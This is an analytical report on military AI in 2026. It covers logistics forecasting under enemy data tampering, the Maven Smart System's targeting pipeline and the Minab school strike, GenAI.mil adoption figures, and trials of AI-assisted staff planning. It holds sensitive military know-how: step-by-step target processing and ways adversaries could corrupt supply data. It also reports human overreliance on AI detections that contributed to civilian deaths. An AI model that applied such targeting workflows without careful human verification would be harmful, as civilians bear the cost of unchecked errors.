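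The Defense Logistics Agency reported that its chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, said in February 2026 that people should not wait for perfect data before using AI. This is sensible in peacetime, when many errors are accidental and partly cancel out. But an enemy who tampered with the data would choose errors that all push in the same harmful direction. Physical counts, independent copies of records and limits on how much software can change without approval would reduce the danger but slow the work somewhat. The records also need to be kept secret, because an enemy who can read them but not change them may still learn where the next attack will come from.

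A cut cable or jammed satellite link causes a different problem, the loss of access to data. The US Army's acquisition chief, Brent Ingraham, said in June that this access was how the Army would win a contested logistics fight, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Push logistics can continue for a while without new data, because supplies keep moving according to the last forecast. But if a unit's forecast is 50 tons a day and it uses 60, it will be 100 tons short after ten days without contact, more than a day and a half of supply. Armed forces can also run models on local computers, which will work through an outage but with increasingly old information.

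The third difficulty, which accurate records and working links would not solve, is that a war with China would be unlike anything in the American records that the models learn from. If nobody has ordered a part for years, a model that relies on past orders will predict no demand for it, even though one bad week of fighting might require hundreds. The enemy can also change demand deliberately, for example by attacking water plants so that the defender needs ships to supply drinking water.

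Planners can instead build a forecast from the war plan:

parts needed = vehicles sent × share damaged × parts per repair

If military planners send 500 vehicles, expect 20% to be damaged in a month, and need two of a part for each repair, they need 200 of that part for the month. If 40% are damaged, they need 400. A language model could help prepare such estimates for thousands of items, drawing on engineering manuals and accounts of other wars, but it can't determine in advance what share of vehicles will be damaged. Planners would probably do best to use it to test their stocks against many possible wars, then buy the items that run short in most of them.

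### Tests under attack

Armed forces have published little evidence on how supply software performs when an opponent is trying to defeat it. The US Marine Corps Logistics Command held a two-week wargame on how to sustain Marines across the Indo-Pacific in a long conflict, using data analysis and what it called an advanced wargaming platform. Such a game can reveal weak points in a supply plan, but that does not show whether AI tools would still work after an enemy had corrupted their data.

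More realistic trials may follow. In June 2026 the US Army's III Armored Corps hired Gallatin AI to use and improve its logistics software in exercises over 18 months, according to Defence Blog's *Gallatin AI wins US Army contract for contested logistics software*. The exercises should run until about the end of 2027.

Wars have tested parts of the system. Transcom's tools worked while Iran was striking back, but its headquarters is in Illinois, far from the missiles. Ukraine's robots have delivered supplies through jamming, mines and drone attacks, mostly with people at the controls. Neither case shows whether a theatre-wide planning system could keep working through a determined attack on its data.

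An exercise could test this by having two staffs supply the same campaign, one with the software and one without, while an opposing team falsifies stock records and cuts the network without warning. The exercise should compare how much each staff delivers and how many units run out of supplies, because a staff that plans in minutes may still send fuel to the wrong place.

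## How AI has changed intelligence processing and targeting

Targeting software has been used in combat on a very large scale, unlike supply software, which has had few combat tests. The United States used the Maven Smart System to help plan strikes on more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days of the 2026 war.

Supporters of all three positions can cite this case. Maven's users mostly sort images, compare reports and coordinate with other offices. This is support work, so the support-first side can count Maven as its biggest success. But that work ends in a strike, and the weapons-first side can reply that a list of targets is of little use without missiles and aircraft. Those who stress organisations can cite the American missiles that hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab, years after an analyst had recorded a warning in a system with no link to the main military database.

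### From a sensor to a strike

Project Maven began in 2017 because American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Satellites also collect more images than analysts can review. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The project first developed computer vision to search the drone video. Palantir then built the Maven Smart System, which shows the results and other intelligence on one map. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the system had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026.

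Suppose a mobile missile launcher is parked beside a road. Maven's users would deal with it in six steps:

1. The platform gathers satellite images, drone video, radar readings, intercepted signals and written reports. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 sources to it by 2024.
2. A computer vision model picks out the launcher and draws a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen.
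3. The analyst accepts or rejects the label. Staff then decide whether the launcher is a lawful target and how urgent it is.
4. The software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit the launcher, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. The request goes up the chain of command. If a commander approves it, the firing unit gets its order through the same system.
6. Drones or satellites show the result and analysts record the damage. The software can review their reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

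Some of the benefit comes from joining these steps, which is as much ordinary software engineering as AI. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

The platform gained large language models in late 2024, when Palantir added Anthropic's Claude. Analysts can use them to question the data in ordinary language, summarise collections of intelligence reports and draft courses of action. The models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections. For example, if a vision model finds the same launcher on Monday and Thursday, a language model could connect the sightings with a report of fuel deliveries and suggest where the launcher will go next. Another tool helps staff check which intelligence they may share with allies, which is usually slow. The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic over limits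 on military use and made agreements with other AI companies.

### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known measure of Maven's value comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the system. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many consider it the most efficient in American military history.

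The exercises started with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Soldiers searched for possible targets, removed any that were unlawful, ranked the rest and assigned them to firing units. Developers improved the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one of the development exercises.

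The comparison is impressive but hard to interpret. Probasco withholds details of the system because it is still in use, and gives no figures for either cell's speed or errors. The practice targets did not shoot back, and the soldiers knew it was an exercise. Satellites, communications and ordinary software also improved in the two decades after 2003, so Maven does not account for the whole difference.

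The figure of 20 also excludes the people who develop the software. At least 21 companies, and possibly as many as 70, helped develop it. When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they needed the developers to improve it. If 200 engineers and other specialists supported the 20 soldiers, the reduction in personnel would be ninefold instead of a hundredfold, although the same engineers could support many cells at once.

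Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the corps's work on Maven, has described a smaller saving. He said a classified study found that staff using Maven could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya's summary of an article in The Economist. Both figures could be right, because planning an invasion is a different job from hitting urgent targets.

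### From 100 targets a day to 5,000

An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced Maven's vision models, said that computer vision had raised the number of targets processed each day from under 100 to 1,000, and that Claude had raised it to 5,000. The figures imply a fiftyfold gain, but they come from this one official.

It is also unclear what counts as processing a target. The NGA's director at the time said Maven could make 1,000 recommendations an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets", according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. That would be 24,000 a day, nearly five times the other official's highest figure. The numbers from actual use in war are much lower. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, says the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to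 find Russian targets for Ukraine in 2022. On some days the corps passed on 70 targets, and the most it passed on in a day was 267.

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. On those figures, a target that took 100 minutes of staff time would need 97 minutes for gathering and three for analysis. If software cut the gathering time by 90%, each target would take 12.7 minutes, and the same staff could process about eight times as many. If gathering took no time at all, they could process about 33 times as many, so a fiftyfold gain would also require faster analysis.

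If Cukor's percentages are about right and the number of staff did not grow, processing 50 times as many targets would leave people only two minutes for each, which is less than they used to spend on analysis alone. One officer in Manson's book described agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

### Why the strikes averaged 340 a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. After three weeks they were hitting 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS estimate that Al-Monitor (2026) cites. They averaged about 340 a day over the 38 days, or 7% of the 5,000 a day that Maven could reportedly process.

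Staff used Maven heavily. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* cites Pentagon figures showing that classified use of the system rose 89% in a month. The amount of text Maven's language models processed on the busiest day rose about 45-fold. But the Pentagon declined to give examples of what this use had produced.

Maven may not be the reason for the pace of the strikes either. CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven. However, the United States could already bomb on a large scale. In 2003, coalition aircraft dropped about 29,000 bombs and missiles on Iraq in roughly a month, or nearly 1,000 a day, although this figure is not directly comparable with the CSIS one because several weapons may have hit the same target. Manson told Tech Policy Press that the number of strikes on Iran "doesn't have to be because of AI".

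The size of the target list gives a rough idea of how much the software could have helped. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in July that 20% of the campaign's chosen targets remained, according to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026). If the 13,000 targets that American forces hit were the other 80%, the full list had about 16,250.

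| Targets processed per day | Days to process the full list | Most strikes per day, if other limits allow 340 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 163 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 340 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 340 |

On these assumptions, the fiftyfold gain in processing could raise the number of strikes at most 3.4 times, all of it from the first improvement, to 1,000 targets a day. This probably overstates the benefit, because staffs can prepare a list of bases and factories before a war. At 100 targets a day, preparing that list would have taken less than six months.

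It is harder to tell what kept the strikes at 340 a day. Some of the difference may not be a bottleneck at all, since a good system should reject most of the vehicles and buildings it examines. The available evidence points to several limits:

- Munitions were scarce. The campaign used about 12 years of Tomahawk purchases, and interceptors mattered too because each round of strikes invited retaliation. In July General Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, privately warned that a shortage of interceptors could make it harder to protect American forces and allies.
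- Worthwhile targets ran short in places. After two weeks of strikes around the Strait of Hormuz that month, Cooper reported that the targets there were mostly exhausted.
- Political approval mattered by July, since the remaining 20% of the original list was available only if President Trump resumed major combat operations. There is no public evidence that slow approval of individual strikes held back the first 38 days.
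- Aircraft and crews must have set some limit, but the Pentagon has not published enough to estimate it.

Faster processing can help even when the number of strikes does not rise, because some targets move. Suppose a launcher stays in place for 30 minutes and an aircraft needs 10 minutes to reach it. If staff take 25 minutes to process the target, the aircraft arrives too late, but if they take 5, it arrives with 15 minutes to spare. Cutting the processing time further, to one minute, would add little. Maven's best contribution in Iran may have been helping forces hit launchers that would otherwise have escaped, but Al-Monitor reports that neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment on how the system had performed.

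### Errors in detection and errors in meaning

In 2017 American special forces in Somalia, among Maven's first users, found it useless and disconnected it. Even after they began to find it helpful, more than half of its detections were wrong. It has improved since, but snow, dense foliage and decoys still caused problems in later use, and its accuracy could fall below 30% in desert terrain, according to officials quoted by Newswav. People can reject false detections only if they have time to check them.

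A correct detection can also lead to a wrongful strike, because detecting a vehicle is not enough to show who is in it. During the 2019 raid in Syria that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the men inside were farm labourers going home from an olive press. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim.

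Shabibi also examined strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that AI had reduced civilian harm there. He reports that harm increased after Maven arrived, but this doesn't show that Maven caused it. The United States had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, and the Pentagon hasn't disclosed which strikes used Maven.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they killed 156 people, including 120 children. Other counts reach 175. In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but it had not done so by late November.

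Most of what is known therefore comes from officials speaking to journalists. The officials agree that the intelligence was out of date. The building had once belonged to a military base, and the target records still treated it as military. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), which relays American reporting on the investigation.

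Accounts differ on how much AI was to blame. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that human reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. But by September, Pentagon investigators had listed overreliance on AI among the causes. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

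These accounts are compatible if the mistake originated outside the software, and the software made people less likely to look for it. Staff believed that Maven was performing a check that its maker says it was never meant to perform. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's scheme, automation is risky when the data are poor, as they were here.

The speed of the campaign doesn't explain the strike on the school well. The school was a fixed building, and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began, so American staff could have examined the site beforehand. The later pace of strikes didn't require hurried checks either. The 104 people needed to check 5,000 targets a day for ten minutes each could spend almost two and a half hours on each target if there were 340 a day. A headquarters loses that extra time if it uses faster software to cut staff or lengthen its target list.

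The investigators listed staffing cuts among the causes of the Minab strike, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). In 2025, the Trump administration also ended a programme the Pentagon had started in 2022 to map where civilians were and analyse the risks to them before an attack, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026).

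AI could have helped to prevent the strike. Computer vision is well suited to comparing new images of a site with old ones, and a language model with access to the analyst's note could have found it. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told Newsweek that armed forces rarely ask for such features "so they don't get them". By November Palantir was promoting its software as a way to protect civilians, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

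American forces made deadly mistakes before they had these tools. They killed 290 people when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, at least 42 in a strike on an Afghan medical facility in 2015, and ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. But a few well-known cases can't show whether AI has made errors more or less common. Judging that would require error rates, which the Pentagon has not published.

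The number of mistakes depends on how many targets a force strikes as well as on its error rate. If one target in 1,000 is a mistake, a force that strikes 100 a day will make about four mistakes in 38 days, and one that strikes 340 a day will make about 13. The faster force would have to cut its error rate by about 70% to keep the number at four. Lewis thinks the most important safeguard is to check the results afterwards, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the tools are making things better or worse.

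### What the strikes achieved

Cooper told the Senate that the 38-day campaign had achieved all its military objectives. He said it had destroyed more than 90% of Iran's 8,000 naval mines and reduced the country's defence industry by 90%, according to CBS News' *CENTCOM chief tells senators Iran's hold on Strait of Hormuz has weakened*. If he is right, the strikes greatly weakened Iran's armed forces.

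The American campaign against Iran did not end the war or give the United States everything it wanted. Afterward Iran still had its nuclear material and its hold on the Strait of Hormuz, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. In November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that used the strait. Up to 800 mines could remain, and even a few can frighten shipping companies away from a narrow strait. Steckler compares the campaign to Vietnam, where the number of bombs dropped was a notoriously poor measure of success.

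Maven is not to blame for all of this, since people set a war's aims. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the systems help generate as many valuable targets as possible, but don't address whether hitting them will bring victory. He thinks leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". Without AI, the United States might have struck fewer targets and still faced the same stalemate.

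The effect on the military balance also depends on the rival. Faster targeting can use up a stockpile sooner, and every missile fired at Iran was one fewer for a war in the Pacific. At 100 targets a day, the United States would have hit 3,800 in 38 days instead of 13,000, and would probably have kept many more of its weapons. By August senior commanders were warning that the war was straining stockpiles, ships and troops, according to ynet's *'Too much, for too long'* (2026). To the extent that Maven raised the number of strikes, it may have strengthened the United States' position against Iran while weakening it against China.

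### Support work, targeting or both

Most of the steps that Maven speeds up count as support work if intelligence processing and planning do.

| Step | Kind of work | Main contribution of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and combining data | Support | Language models can search and summarise reports |
| Finding possible targets | Support | Computer vision searches images |
| Checking that a target is real and lawful | Both | AI can compare records, but people must decide |
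| Matching a weapon to the target | Both | Algorithms rank the options |
| Approving and carrying out the strike | Combat | Software passes on requests and orders |
| Assessing the damage | Support | AI can review reports and update the list |

Ukraine offers a useful test of how much credit intelligence processing and targeting each deserve, because different armies did the two jobs. In 2022 Americans used Maven to find "points of interest", and Ukrainians decided what to attack. The information became more useful after Ukraine received HIMARS launchers, which could hit more of the places that Maven had identified.

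When hitting targets takes both software to find them and weapons to reach them, whichever arrives second appears to have made the difference. Suppose the Americans used Maven to send Ukraine 70 good targets a day, and Ukraine could reach ten of them with its older guns. If the new launchers then let it reach 50, they would seem to account for the 40 extra hits. But if the launchers had come first and Ukraine could find only ten targets by itself, Maven would seem to account for the same 40. In Iran the United States already had the aircraft and missiles, so it is easy to give the software too much credit.

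The size of Maven's gain is a problem for the support-first side. Even a tenfold increase in target processing is far larger than the 3.5% improvement in the Defense Logistics Agency's simulated forecasts. So far the record looks more like one very successful programme with a direct link to weapons than like Sweeney's many "bronze bullets".

Cheap drones could strengthen that link. Maven's highest reported capacity was of little use in Iran because American forces were hitting only 340 targets a day. Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or about 6,700 a day. Drone pilots find many of their own targets and often need several drones for each one, but a force with that many weapons could still use far more of the targets Maven can process. If missiles remain scarce and expensive, further gains in processing speed will add little to the number of strikes.

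## Whether AI improves headquarters staff work

Besides producing target lists, a military headquarters staff turns a superior's instructions into a plan, writes the orders to carry it out, and produces many reports, forms and briefings that have little to do with any operation. Language models now help with all of this. The published user counts mostly reflect office paperwork, but the best measurements of their effect come from tests of planning.

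### From a mission to an order

Suppose a division orders one of its brigades to seize a bridge by dawn. The brigade's staff begins with mission analysis, which means working out what the order requires. They list the tasks stated in the order, such as seizing the bridge, and the tasks it implies, such as clearing mines from the approach road. They also list what the brigade lacks, what it may not do, and where the enemy is probably waiting. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) treats mission analysis as the step that needs the most precision, because mistakes in it tend to produce flawed plans.

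The staff then develops several courses of action. The brigade might attack straight along the road, or cross the river upstream in boats and approach the bridge from behind. Officers test each plan against the enemy's likely reactions, compare the results on criteria such as time and expected losses, and recommend one. Once the commander has chosen a plan, the staff writes an order in five parts: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and control.

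| Step | What language models can do |
|---|---|
| Receiving the mission | Search and summarise the order and its annexes |
| Mission analysis | List tasks, limits, shortages and gaps in the intelligence |
| Developing courses of action | Draft many alternatives quickly |
| Playing them against the enemy | Write the simulation scenario and suggest enemy moves |
| Comparing and choosing | Draft the comparison, while the commander decides |
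| Issuing orders | Draft the text and look for contradictions |

### How many people use GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models. It added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, told a conference that about 80,000 people in the defence department used generative AI before the portal existed. He said that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about 500,000 of them used it nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 2026).

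In the same week, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that GenAI.mil had had more than 2 million users in a single week, according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). The two figures can't both be up-to-date counts of people, because everyone who used the portal that week also belongs in the total who have ever used it. Mazol's figure was probably old. The Pentagon had reported almost 1.7 million users by the start of July, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026), and the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok may have attracted more. The weekly figure may also count some people twice, for example if they used two of the models.

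An earlier claim about daily use is harder to believe. In June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop (2026). But the portal had processed only about 57 million prompts by late May, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 350,000 a day since the launch, and 1.5 million daily users would have sent more than four times as many even at one prompt each. Michael was probably citing the number of people who had tried the portal at least once, which the Pentagon's chief AI office put at 1.6 million later that month.

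Staff had also built 100,000 AI agents on GenAI.mil by April, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Many are probably little more than saved instructions for a repeated chore, such as filling in travel forms. Google, which supplies the tool for building them, has since put the total above 500,000 in a page it sponsored, *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*. Neither figure shows how many agents staff still use.

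A person familiar with OpenAI's military business told Fortune that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and involves routine documents in personnel, logistics and contracting (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). The Pentagon's versions of ChatGPT and Grok handle only unclassified material, so they can't do much of the planning for real operations. Mazol said the Pentagon would extend these models to its secret and top-secret networks.

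These figures measure how much staff use AI, not whether it improves their work. Staff also had reasons to open GenAI.mil besides its usefulness. On launch day, for example, their computers showed them a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI". The best counterargument comes from CNAS (2026), which argues that the Pentagon has adopted AI faster and on a larger scale than most large companies, though many people had thought its bureaucracy would prevent this. Nine months after the portal's launch, half a million people were using it nearly every day. That is also fairly good evidence that they find it helpful, but it doesn't show whether their offices make fewer mistakes or finish work sooner.

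### Reports to Congress and secret documents

Pentagon officials have boasted of using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Leodex's *Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform cuts report drafting from weeks to hours* reports that drafting time fell from about 200 hours to about 5. If these are hours of staff time, the platform saves nearly five weeks of one person's work per report. But Congress asks for some reports partly to make officials examine a problem, and officials may be able to meet the requirement with a quick draft without examining the problem much.

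Faster drafting may also lead staff to write more documents. Suppose that 20 people each spend an hour reading and approving a report. If the report takes 200 hours to draft, it takes 220 hours of staff time in all. If drafting takes only 5 hours, the total falls to 25. But an office that then wrote nine times as many reports would spend 225 hours and save no time. This is unlikely with reports to Congress, because Congress decides how many it wants. The risk is greater with internal memos and briefings, which nobody limits. Models can summarise those for busy readers, but it would be better not to write the unnecessary ones.

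In October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot that uses AI to decide how secret a document is. The Defense Department has six months to begin a small-scale trial of the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). If the trial succeeds, the system will become the single reference for all the department's original classification decisions. Hundreds of specially authorised officials now make those decisions, often with outdated tools and many errors.

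The department also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At a minute a page, reviewing them would take about 2.3 million hours, or a year's work for 1,300 people. Software could do it much faster, but a 1% error rate would leave 1.4 million pages misclassified. Josh Wallin of CNAS told DefenseScoop that marking a document too low can expose a plan to an enemy, and marking it too high may keep it from allies who need it. An enemy could also piece together a secret from several released documents that are harmless on their own, so checking pages one at a time isn't enough. People make these mistakes too, and the pilot will be much more informative if it measures their error rate as well as the software's.

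Of these office uses, classification perhaps has the clearest link to fighting, because it affects who can see which data. Any benefit is still some way off.

### Tests of AI-assisted planning

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes a test at the US Army's Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students analysed a mission in the usual way with minimal help from AI. Two others built AI agents on a Palantir platform and gave them the same scenario. One agent worked through the whole order, another specialised in intelligence about the enemy and terrain, a third combined their work, and a fourth turned the results into a briefing.

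The larger team took about five hours and the pair took two, including one spent setting up the agents. That is 70 hours of staff time against 4. The pair's briefing was 60% equivalent to the other team's, or 90% without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. It also lacked some elements, including risk assessments, because the instructions hadn't covered them properly. Even if two more people had needed five hours each to fill these gaps, the total would have been 14 hours.

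The AI's problem and mission statements were clearer and more concise than the students'. But the score measured how closely the AI's work matched the students', so improving on their analysis could have lowered the AI's score. Weist and Kepley don't say who did the scoring, or whether the scorers knew which team produced which briefing. The test also compared only one team with one pair. The agents ran on models comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from early 2025. Newer models can draw maps and diagrams by writing code, so the result probably understates what such a pair could do now.

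The US Air Force ran three experiments in 2025, called DASH, on planning under time pressure. It said that in the first, AI made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made. In the second, which involved matching aircraft and weapons to a set of targets, human staff wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds. But some of the AI's plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools.

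DASH-3, in Las Vegas that September, compared AI tools from six companies with American, Canadian and British personnel. The problems ranged from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. People took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% were sound. The best AI tool was right 97% of the time, and the tools were up to 90% faster than people, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

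The test favoured the AI tools. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, put them under stress and had them read about 20 pages of background beforehand, much of which they forgot. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data so that its software could read them. The comparison also sets the best of six tools (97%) against the human participants in general (48%). Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, said that none of the tools was ready for real operations and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out.

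Thunderforge is the closest of these projects to being used in a working headquarters. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, hired Scale AI to build planning tools for the American commands responsible for the Pacific and Europe. The tools were to draft plans, automate routine staff work and test courses of action in simulated wargames. The Pacific command planned to use them that year in Pacific Sentry, an exercise in which its staff faces a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025).

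In the main published result, teams with AI completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, and their work was of equal or better quality. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) credits this to "a leading defense research organization" without naming it. The number of participants and the method of judging quality are not public. Scale AI applies the figure more broadly in its advertising. Its *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time" by 36%, although mission analysis is only part of planning.

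| Test | Without AI | With AI | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army staff college | 14 students | Two students with agents | 5 hours against 2 | 60% equivalent, or 90% without visual slides |
| DASH-2 | Human staff | AI tools | 3 plans in 16 minutes against 10 in 8 seconds | Subtle errors in some AI plans |
| DASH-3 | American, Canadian and British personnel | Tools from six companies | 19 minutes against as little as 2 | 48% sound against 97% for the best tool |
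| Thunderforge | Control groups of undisclosed size | Planning teams with AI | 36% faster | Equal or better |

Cutting mission analysis by 36% saves much less time than cutting all planning by 36%. By a US Army rule of thumb, a division that must attack in 72 hours should spend no more than a third of that time, or 24 hours, on its own planning and leave 48 for its brigades to prepare. If mission analysis takes a quarter of the 24 hours, cutting it by 36% would give the brigades about two more hours, while cutting all the division's planning by 36% would give them nearly nine.

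Speed matters more when a plan has to change during fighting. In a separate Air Force experiment in late 2025, staff used AI to replan missions after setbacks such as bad weather and closed air bases, according to DefenseScoop (2025). A headquarters that can replan in minutes may save aircraft that would otherwise fly to a closed runway.

### When checking takes longer than planning

Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the DASH experiments, concluded from the errors in DASH-2 that people would have to check AI plans "for the foreseeable future". Checking limits how much time the software can save:

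minutes per sound plan = (minutes to draft + minutes to check) ÷ share of plans that are sound

The table applies this to the DASH-3 results, treating 19 minutes as the time people needed for each plan. The ten minutes for checking are an assumption.

| | Minutes to draft | Minutes to check | Share sound | Minutes per sound plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, no checking | 19 | 0 | 48% | 40 |
| Best AI tool, no checking | 2 | 0 | 97% | 2 |
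| People, with checking | 19 | 10 | 48% | 60 |
| Best AI tool, with checking | 2 | 10 | 97% | 12 |

Checking reduces the AI's speed advantage from about twentyfold to fivefold. Faster drafting would then save almost no time, because even an instant draft would need ten minutes of checking. Having more plans can make the staff slower. Checking all ten of the AI's plans in DASH-2 would take a staff 100 minutes, while writing and checking three of its own would take 46.

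Scale AI calls manual review of every piece of data a "fatal bottleneck" and wants commanders to supervise the software's reasoning instead. That would save time, but it would also remove the step most likely to catch a subtle error. The DASH-3 results, however, weaken the case for checking everything. If the same rates held in real operations, an unchecked plan picked at random would be bad 52% of the time if people wrote it and 3% of the time if the best tool did. Staffs could also leave simple checks to software, such as whether a sensor works in cloud, and spend their time on questions of risk and purpose.

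Language models may be unsuited to some calculations. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, found that Donovan, a system from Scale AI, was poor at computation and at reasoning about geography. Planners need both to work out, for example, whether two columns of trucks will reach the same crossroads at once. The usual remedy is to have the model use ordinary mapping and scheduling software, which newer models do much better.

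### Practice, staff size and computing capacity

Junior officers learn what a brigade can do partly by writing the estimates that AI now drafts. Weist and Kepley accept that officers could lose skills or trust a well-written draft too readily, and that arguments within a staff can reveal problems that are hard to see in a polished document. But they argue that AI frees officers to concentrate on framing the problem and exercising judgement, which may sharpen their skills. Their experiment didn't test either possibility.

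AI can also give officers more practice. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a planned competition in which Marines and others will fight an AI-controlled enemy in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. A language model will help them review their decisions afterwards. An officer who fights 50 simulated battles a year might learn more than one who writes 50 estimates, provided the officer still has to plan a few of the battles without help.

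The college test suggests that staffs could shrink. A smaller headquarters would be easier to move and hide, which could matter more than the salaries saved in a war against drones and missiles. But the ratio of 14 people to two exaggerates the possible cut. A headquarters works day and night, so keeping two people on duty takes at least six in eight-hour shifts. It also needs spare people to replace casualties and to take over when the network fails, and it may need new specialists. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has already put technical experts into the 82nd Airborne Division and the 18th Airborne Corps to help them use GenAI.mil. This fits Lindsay's argument that automation creates work of its own.

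Computing capacity is another constraint. "AI is getting put into everything," Stanley said in September. "That scares me, mainly because of capacity." He proposes matching the model to the job, since a small model can fill in a travel form and leave the largest ones free for harder work. This should help in peacetime, but in a war many headquarters would need the largest models at once, and the Pentagon would have to decide which headquarters' requests to process first.

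### What a decisive test would look like

A convincing test of AI in planning would randomly assign many staffs of similar experience to work with or without the software. All would get the same mission and deadline, and enough time to learn their tools. Each staff would be timed until it had checked its plan and issued an order. Officers who didn't know which plans involved AI would grade them. Because a plan can read well and still fail, an opposing team would then fight against each one in a simulation.

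The test would have to be much larger than the one at the staff college. If AI raised the share of sound plans from 48% to 70%, researchers would need about 80 independent plans from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Some trials could include false records and network cuts. Repeating the test a year later with the software switched off would show whether its regular users had lost skill.

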